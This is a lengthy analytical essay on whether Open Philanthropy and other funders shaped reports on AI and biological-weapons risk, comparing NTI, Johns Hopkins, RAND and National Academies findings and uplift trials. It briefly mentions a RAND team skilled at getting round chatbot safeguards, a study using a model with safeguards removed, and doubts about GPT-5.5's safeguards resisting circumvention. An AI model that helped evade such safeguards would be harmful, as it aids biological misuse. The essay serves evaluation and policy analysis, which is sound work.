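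Across all three, the report lists barriers that no AI model removes by itself: money, equipment, materials and the practical skill that people gain only by working in a laboratory. The group was divided, and the report states that there was no attempt to produce a consensus, so the 27 people it names can't all be counted as endorsing it.

The report's framing is more alarming than these findings. Its subtitle includes "Preventing Catastrophe", and it warned that AI tools could cause a global biological catastrophe and that the risks required urgent action. But it reported broad agreement among experts only that the tools were likely to pose "some biosecurity risks". Nancy Connell complained that the funder's money encouraged staff at Johns Hopkins to describe threats as catastrophic. The same influence might explain the difference between the NTI report's framing and its findings, but a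 simpler explanation is that NTI's founders set it up to prevent mass-casualty attacks.

### The six recommendations

Carter and colleagues made the recommendations in their own name and noted that the experts did not necessarily agree with them. They called for:

1. An international "AI-Bio Forum" where AI developers and biosecurity experts would work out safeguards and share good practice.
2. Faster and more flexible national rule-making, with expiry dates for experimental bodies and a willingness to drop approaches that fail.
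3. Wider use of safeguards that already existed, such as testing models before release, letting users report hazards, training models to refuse some requests and controlling access.
4. Research on options with open questions, including limits on access to design tools, computing power and training data.
5. Stronger checks at the point where a digital design becomes a physical thing, above all through screening of DNA orders and customers.
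6. More investment in pandemic preparedness, including AI tools for early detection and rapid response.

The last two would be worth doing even if AI added nothing to the danger, because DNA screening and better vaccines also protect against natural disease and misuse that doesn't involve AI. The report was cautious about the most restrictive ideas. Many experts doubted that controlling computing power would reduce biological risk, because people could train many design tools on modest equipment, and the report left the question open.

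NTI had an institutional stake in two of the proposals. It was already setting up an international body to promote DNA screening, and the report recommended support for that body by name. NTI also now runs an AIxBio Global Forum that closely resembles the report's first recommendation. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant paid for work on gene synthesis, so the funder's interests, NTI's plans and the report's advice all favoured screening. This overlap is a reason to check the argument for screening on its merits, which is fairly easy to do, but it has little bearing on how dangerous AI is.

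### Who paid for the report

NTI's 2023 report thanks Fidelity Charitable "for supporting this work". Fidelity Charitable sponsors donor-advised funds. A donor gives money to the sponsor, which becomes its legal owner. The donor then recommends a charity, and the sponsor sends the grant. Donors can choose to remain anonymous. The acknowledgement therefore identifies the organisation that sent the money but not the donor or donors who recommended the grant.

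Neither critics nor defenders can use the note to establish whether Open Philanthropy or someone connected with an AI company paid for the report. NTI could settle the question by naming the donor, if it knows the name and the donor agrees.

The report would have had some link to Open Philanthropy even if its donor had no connection to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's two-year grant of December 2021 was still running in October 2023, and Open Philanthropy made the $7.8 million grant that same year. Three of the authors worked for the programme those grants supported, so the money may have covered some of their time.

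### The programme in 2026

NTI now publishes regular surveys of AI and biology, based partly on interviews with experts. The spring 2026 *AIxBio Horizon Scan* describes steady, incremental progress up to the start of April. The experts thought protein design tools had been refined but had not fundamentally changed. Large biological models still did badly on cases unlike their training data, including the effects of mutations in viruses. Automated laboratories could handle particular workflows but not the range of tasks a human researcher performs.

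The scan also covers three recent studies of uplift in people without expertise. This evidence didn't exist when Carter and colleagues wrote their report, and it bears directly on what their experts disagreed about.

- A randomised controlled trial compared novices doing hands-on laboratory tasks and found no statistically significant benefit from using a language model.
- In another study of laboratory work, the group with a language model completed more of its objectives, but the study was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.
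- A third study looked at biology tasks that people do entirely on a computer, and found substantial uplift.

NTI fairly called the overall picture mixed, but its reading of the first trial goes a little further than the result it reports. NTI took the trial to suggest that practical skill was still a significant barrier as of mid-2025. That is plausible and fits what many laboratory scientists had told Carter and colleagues, but a trial can miss a modest benefit if it has too few participants or if hardly anyone in either group finishes the task. NTI warned about low statistical power in the second study but not in the first, and it gave no sample sizes or effect sizes for any of the three. Readers of the scan alone can conclude that the first trial failed to detect an effect, but not that the effect was zero or even small.

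The first trial lends some support to the experts who stressed laboratory skill in 2023, while the computer tasks lend some to those who thought chatbots would help beginners. The results also become outdated quickly. In a late addition to the scan, NTI noted that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, had made meaningful gains on biological tests. Both companies judged that their models gave meaningful help to users with some technical background, but not the equivalent of expert help with a novel catastrophic weapon. Here NTI, like Johns Hopkins, relied largely on developers' reports on their own products, though it added that SecureBio was unsure how well GPT-5.5's biological safeguards would resist circumvention.

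How NTI presented the studies counts in favour of its judgement. It put the null result first and said that such studies are much better evidence of real risk than written biology tests. An institution that only wanted to please a worried funder could have led with the finding of substantial uplift. However, it is easier to report someone else's null result than to publish one's own.

NTI's policy message has changed less than the evidence. Its 2023 report called for urgent action, and in spring 2026 NTI warned that the window for effective oversight "continues to narrow". NTI could reasonably argue that safeguards take years to build, so governments should start before the evidence is conclusive. But if its warnings are equally urgent whether results are good, bad or mixed, readers can learn little from them about the latest results.

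NTI doesn't want AI development in biology to stop. Jordan's slogan in September was "Guardrails, not brakes", and the programme's recent projects are mostly technical. One would attach a signed record to a designed DNA or protein sequence so that recipients can see where the sequence came from. Another is a working group, launched with Concordia AI in summer 2026, that aims to standardise tests of biological capability. SecureBio, another Open Philanthropy grantee, gives the group technical advice.

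### Money from OpenAI

In August 2026 NTI accepted a grant from OpenAI, whose products it assesses. OpenAI chose 14 organisations, including NTI, from more than 400 applicants to receive grants for work to ensure that advances in AI benefit everyone, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*. NTI will study how AI developers and biosecurity experts can share information about biological risks across borders and between laboratories, and the legal obstacles to doing so.

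NTI's cash grant from OpenAI is probably small. OpenAI committed $1 million in total to 14 grants, or about $71,000 each if split equally, but NTI's share isn't public. Each recipient can also get up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. The credits could be worth much more than the cash, although they cost OpenAI less than their face value and NTI can't pay salaries with them. Hayley Severance, the programme's deputy vice president, told Scientific American that NTI would use the credits to help tag information and expand its analysis.

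This grant can't have affected the 2023 report, which came out almost three years earlier, but it matters for what NTI publishes next. The project concerns what companies like OpenAI should disclose and to whom, so OpenAI has an interest in its conclusions. OpenAI also gives NTI access to people and information that NTI would need for the work in any case. If NTI received an equal share of the cash, the grant would be worth less than 3 per cent of the annual value of Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant, so NTI could afford to lose it. Losing the cooperation of AI developers would probably hurt the programme more, and NTI depended on that cooperation before OpenAI paid it anything.

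## Do bodies with other funding reach different conclusions?

Johns Hopkins and NTI both received a lot of money from Open Philanthropy, so comparing them can't show how that funding affects conclusions. RAND and the US National Academies are better comparisons. RAND, also a grantee, has published both a reassuring result and an alarming one. The National Academies studied AI and biology with money from the Defense Department.

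### RAND's null result and its later warning

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* lists the grant as support for fellowships and research on emerging technology, while Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) described it as money for research on the risks of advanced AI. Politico also reported a $10 million grant for biosecurity in May, which Open Philanthropy later put at $14 million. Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million in October 2023, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend all of this money at his discretion. Politico called him a luminary of effective altruism. In September 2023, he joined a trust that helps govern Anthropic.

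RAND is large enough to operate without the money. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy’s Most Important Partners* put RAND's annual revenue at $357 million, about 83 per cent of it from federal sources. Even if all $30 million counted as income for 2023, it would be about 8 per cent of total revenue. Matheny allocated a later $6 million gift from Open Philanthropy to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which probably depends on the funder much more than RAND as a whole does.

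RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that strict guidelines "prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". Most institutions would say the same, but RAND soon published a result that provided some test of that claim.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether chatbots helped people plan an attack. They formed 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had one of two chatbots. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks on a written plan. Nobody did any laboratory work. Four biologists and four security specialists then scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean, so a plan that was strong on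 one side but very weak on the other received a low score.

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. The p-value for this difference was 0.64, meaning that if the chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Teams with one of the two chatbots did slightly better than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other did somewhat worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan was rated satisfactory.

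The trial was small, with four teams in one group and eight in the other, so the published scores are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8 at the 95 per cent confidence level. A gain of 0.8 would have been worrying. Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists against treating the result as conclusive. Mouton and colleagues said that the make-up of a team seemed to matter more than access to a chatbot. An extra team with experience in getting round chatbots' safeguards scored highest of all, at 5.24, but its biology score came mainly from careful reading of published research. Fewer judges scored this team, and they skipped the discussion that lowered the other teams' marks.

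RAND's funding statement lists "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations". Open Philanthropy was one of those supporters, so it may have paid for part of the trial, but the statement names no donor. In the acknowledgements, Mouton and colleagues thank Matheny for stressing the importance of this research, and Jeff Alstott for overseeing the portfolio it belonged to. Politico described Alstott as a well-known effective altruist who had circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI in April 2023. If Open Philanthropy's money or outlook determined results at RAND, it would likely have done so in this trial, but the trial found no effect.

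The gifts to RAND also continued, with $2.5 million in April 2024, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, and $10 million in September 2025 for AI evaluation and testing, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026). This is decent evidence that the funder doesn't punish null results, though a null result about the chatbots of summer 2023 was not very inconvenient for it. Mouton and colleagues recommended further testing as models improved, which Open Philanthropy likes to fund.

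RAND's next prominent paper on the subject reached the opposite conclusion. In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in June that safety assessments put too much faith in tacit knowledge, which is skill gained by practice that is hard to put into words. They pointed to a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal expertise, and to detailed written accounts of how scientists construct viruses. If the important steps can be written down, a chatbot can explain them. They also questioned three models from 2024 about recreating a known virus and judged the guidance accurate.

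Brent and McKelvey's evidence is weaker than that from the randomised trial of laboratory work that NTI later reviewed, which found no statistically significant benefit from a language model. Dialogues with a chatbot can show that its text is accurate, but not that a novice could act on it or would have done worse with a search engine. Brent and McKelvey also wrote in June that the time for better tests to make a difference "may have already closed". RAND's own edition, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, appeared on 31 December 2025. Its abstract omits that claim and says that better tests might help but broader measures may still be needed.

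The two papers show that Open Philanthropy's grantees don't always report danger. They don't rule out that the money has an effect, because the models, researchers and methods all changed between the papers. Better models or the lack of a control group could explain the change in conclusion.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which works on US biodefence policy, is a grantee too. It received a two-year grant of $5.2 million in July 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense — General Support (2022)*. It received another two-year grant, of $4.6 million, in January 2025. Its bipartisan membership offers some protection against partisan bias but doesn't give it a separate source of money.

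### The National Academies

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is the best comparison available. The Defense Department requested the study, as President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required, and funded it with the Army Research Office and the National Academy of Sciences. Open Philanthropy is not listed as a sponsor, but its grantee RAND may have helped prompt the study, since Politico reported that RAND played a crucial part in drafting the order.

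The committee looked mainly at AI tools trained on biological data, and what it found depended on how complicated the design task was.

- **Toxins and other simple molecules.** Existing tools could design these, and some designs might get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The harm would probably stay local.
- **Making an existing pathogen more dangerous.** Tools might model a few relevant features, but they lacked enough data and could not handle the complexity of how a pathogen behaves.
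- **Designing a new virus from scratch.** No available tool could do this, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

The committee added that someone would still have to make and test any design physically, and that AI did not necessarily make this easier. These findings describe the tools of early 2025 and may not hold for later ones. The committee expected change and recommended that the government decide in advance what to watch for. For example, if somebody collects data linking viral sequences to how easily a virus spreads, the government should check whether new models can use that data to design threats.

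Much of this matches what the grantees had already said. Carter and colleagues had reported for NTI in 2023 that predicting the behaviour of a whole pathogen was much harder than designing a protein, and the NTI and National Academies reports both favoured better screening of DNA orders. Pannu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins had complained about the lack of evidence, and the National Academies also found "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of biological tools. A committee with different funding therefore supported the grantees' more careful technical claims.

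The National Academies differed from NTI in emphasis, putting the benefits of AI first where NTI had led with catastrophe. Their news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller 2025), did the same. The committee wanted the government to fund large public datasets and new biological models, and to monitor dangerous kinds of data as they appeared. Pannu and co-authors at Johns Hopkins later proposed restricting access to a narrow band of such data. A committee member wrote in The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian". Critics of Open Philanthropy would expect NTI to emphasize the risks more, but the two institutions' founding purposes could explain the difference equally well.

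The people involved weren't entirely separate either. Gigi Kwik Gronvall of Johns Hopkins sat on the 12-member committee, McKelvey of RAND was one of nine reviewers, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety contributed to the committee's first information-gathering meeting. But the study staff included Nancy Connell, who had accused the Johns Hopkins center of chasing Open Philanthropy's money. This mix makes it hard to argue that one side controlled the report.

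### Government reviews and a sceptic

In January 2024, the month of RAND's trial, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a US government body, also concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) quotes that finding and agrees with it, adding that information is only one part of what an attacker needs. Politico reported in October 2023 that Senator Todd Young, a member of the commission, was helped in that work by a fellow from the Horizon Institute, whose fellowships Open Philanthropy funded. This connection evidently didn't stop the commission from reaching a reassuring conclusion.

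A year later the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review backed by about 30 governments, described growing evidence that general-purpose AI was lowering some barriers for both novices and experts. It acknowledged that key evidence remained confidential, so readers cannot check part of this finding.

| Source | Backing | What it assessed | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biotechnology commission, January 2024 | US government | Chatbots | No significant increase in risk |
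| Mouton and colleagues, January 2024 | RAND, a grantee | Chatbots of summer 2023 | No significant difference in attack plans |
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | Governments | General-purpose AI | Growing evidence of lower barriers |
| National Academies, March 2025 | Defense Department and the Academy | Biological tools | Could design toxins, but not new viruses |
| Brent and McKelvey, June 2025 | RAND, a grantee | Chatbots of 2024 | Models already increase the risk |

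Among reports on chatbots, the date predicts the finding better than the funder does. In early 2024, a grantee and a government commission both found little added risk, and in 2025 a grantee and a government-backed review were both more worried. Five reports are too few to prove much, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* was still sceptical in December 2024. But if Open Philanthropy's money were the main cause of concern, the government bodies should not have grown more worried along with the grantees.

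The latest government view is cautious. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* told Congress that AI could increase a person's knowledge or skills in biology, but that AI's designs might not work and might pose no risk. It also described a White House policy of 5 November that requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must check both customers and orders. NTI had long argued for such screening. The administration is unlikely to have adopted the policy out of deference to Open Philanthropy, since its own AI adviser had blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public fear of AI. But screening is useful against misuse with or without AI, so the policy is weak evidence of how dangerous the government thinks AI is.

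Deborah Raji, a Mozilla fellow and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, is a sceptic outside Open Philanthropy's circle. According to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a study by researchers funded by Open Philanthropy infuriated her because it presented as dangerous "stuff that you can literally Google and find online". Raji specialises in the harm AI does to marginalised groups, not in biological weapons. But Mouton and colleagues, who work at an Open Philanthropy grantee, cited her remark and noted that one of their own teams had made a similar observation.

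### The missing comparison group

Raji's objection was also the main point of 1a3orn's November 2023 essay on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. 1a3orn proposed two tests for any claim that a chatbot makes bioweapons easier to build. The chatbot has to provide information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and the lack of that information has to be a serious obstacle. If equipment and practical skill are 99.9 per cent of the difficulty, even a chatbot that teaches perfectly removes almost none of it.

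Two experiments failed the first test because neither had a group that tried the same task with only a search engine. In one, students without scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemics and got worrying answers. Policy papers still cited it as evidence of what chatbots add. In the other, run by SecureBio, people with some training in biology questioned an open model whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The participants found several of the steps they were looking for, but not all.

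One of the SecureBio authors replied that a search-only group would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the team had discussed one beforehand but decided against it. The author also agreed that the paper did not show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts. But the author stood by the warning about future models, arguing that a chatbot, unlike a pile of documents, is useful as a cheap expert tutor. The author asked whether doubters would also bet that chatbots would make no difference to pharmaceutical research over the next three to ten years. 1a3orn answered that a tutor in ordinary biotechnology would be nearly as useful to an attacker as one willing to discuss weapons, so restricting only the second would achieve little.

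The argument about tutors is good, but it is about the future, and 1a3orn was right that the experiment added almost nothing to it.

The accusation that Open Philanthropy paid for a predetermined answer is harder to sustain. The funded study that Smith cited counts against it, and so does a paper that 1a3orn's own essay praised. That paper, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that developing a weapon is a much bigger obstacle than knowing how to make one. A commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded that institute too.

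These weak experiments came from newer groups, so the charge applies only partly to older institutions such as Johns Hopkins and NTI. The distinction between chatbots and design tools in NTI's 2023 report came from Jonas Sandbrink, who had received a $77,000 grant from Open Philanthropy and whose paper 1a3orn also examined. 1a3orn mostly objected to how other people used the paper, since Sandbrink had called the risks largely speculative and asked for careful experiments. An older institution can run no weak experiments itself and still pass on a claim that sounds more certain each time someone repeats it.

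### Researchers who would not give their names

1a3orn could attack the funder under a pseudonym, but several professionals told Politico in December 2023 that they couldn't risk doing so openly. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes the two anonymous biosecurity researchers who doubted that AI would significantly raise the risk. It also quotes a researcher who feared losing funding and said the field had skipped research into the question "Is there risk?" Another called effective altruism's spread through Washington "an epic infiltration" and wanted to avoid trouble with funders linked to it.

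Berger replied for Open Philanthropy that there was "genuine and important expert disagreement" and that his organisation did not want to hide it. Nobody in the article named a grant that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn over a dissenting opinion. RAND's experience after its null result also suggests that the fear may be exaggerated, though it can still keep people quiet.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom 60 are worried about AI and 40 are not. If 50 of the worried ones say so in public, but only 10 of the doubters do, an outsider who counts public statements will conclude that 83 per cent of experts are worried, when the true figure is 60 per cent. This can happen without lies or threats wherever one donor is so large that cautious researchers would rather not annoy it. Silence is weak evidence of agreement in such a field, because people who agree and people who are afraid to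 disagree both stay silent.

### When two reports count as one

Shared sources cause a similar problem. Suppose a reader puts the odds that AI substantially raises the risk of a biological catastrophe at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. A report then appears that would be three times more likely to be published if AI does raise the risk substantially than if it does not. That report triples the odds to 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. A second report of the same quality, from people who investigated separately, triples them again to 9 to 4, or 69 per cent.

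If the second report only repeats the first, the reader should stay at 43 per cent, however eminent its authors. Most real cases are in between. A second report that drew on many of the same experts but added some work of its own might multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, which gives 53 per cent.

Some overlaps are easy to spot. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), a warning published in Nature, has five authors, including McKelvey of RAND and both the director and deputy director of the Johns Hopkins center. Counting it once for RAND and again for Johns Hopkins would mean multiplying by three twice for one article. The National Academies' report should get much closer to a full multiplier, since its money and most of its committee came from elsewhere. But its main subject was biological tools, so it should change a reader's opinion about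 those much more than about chatbots.
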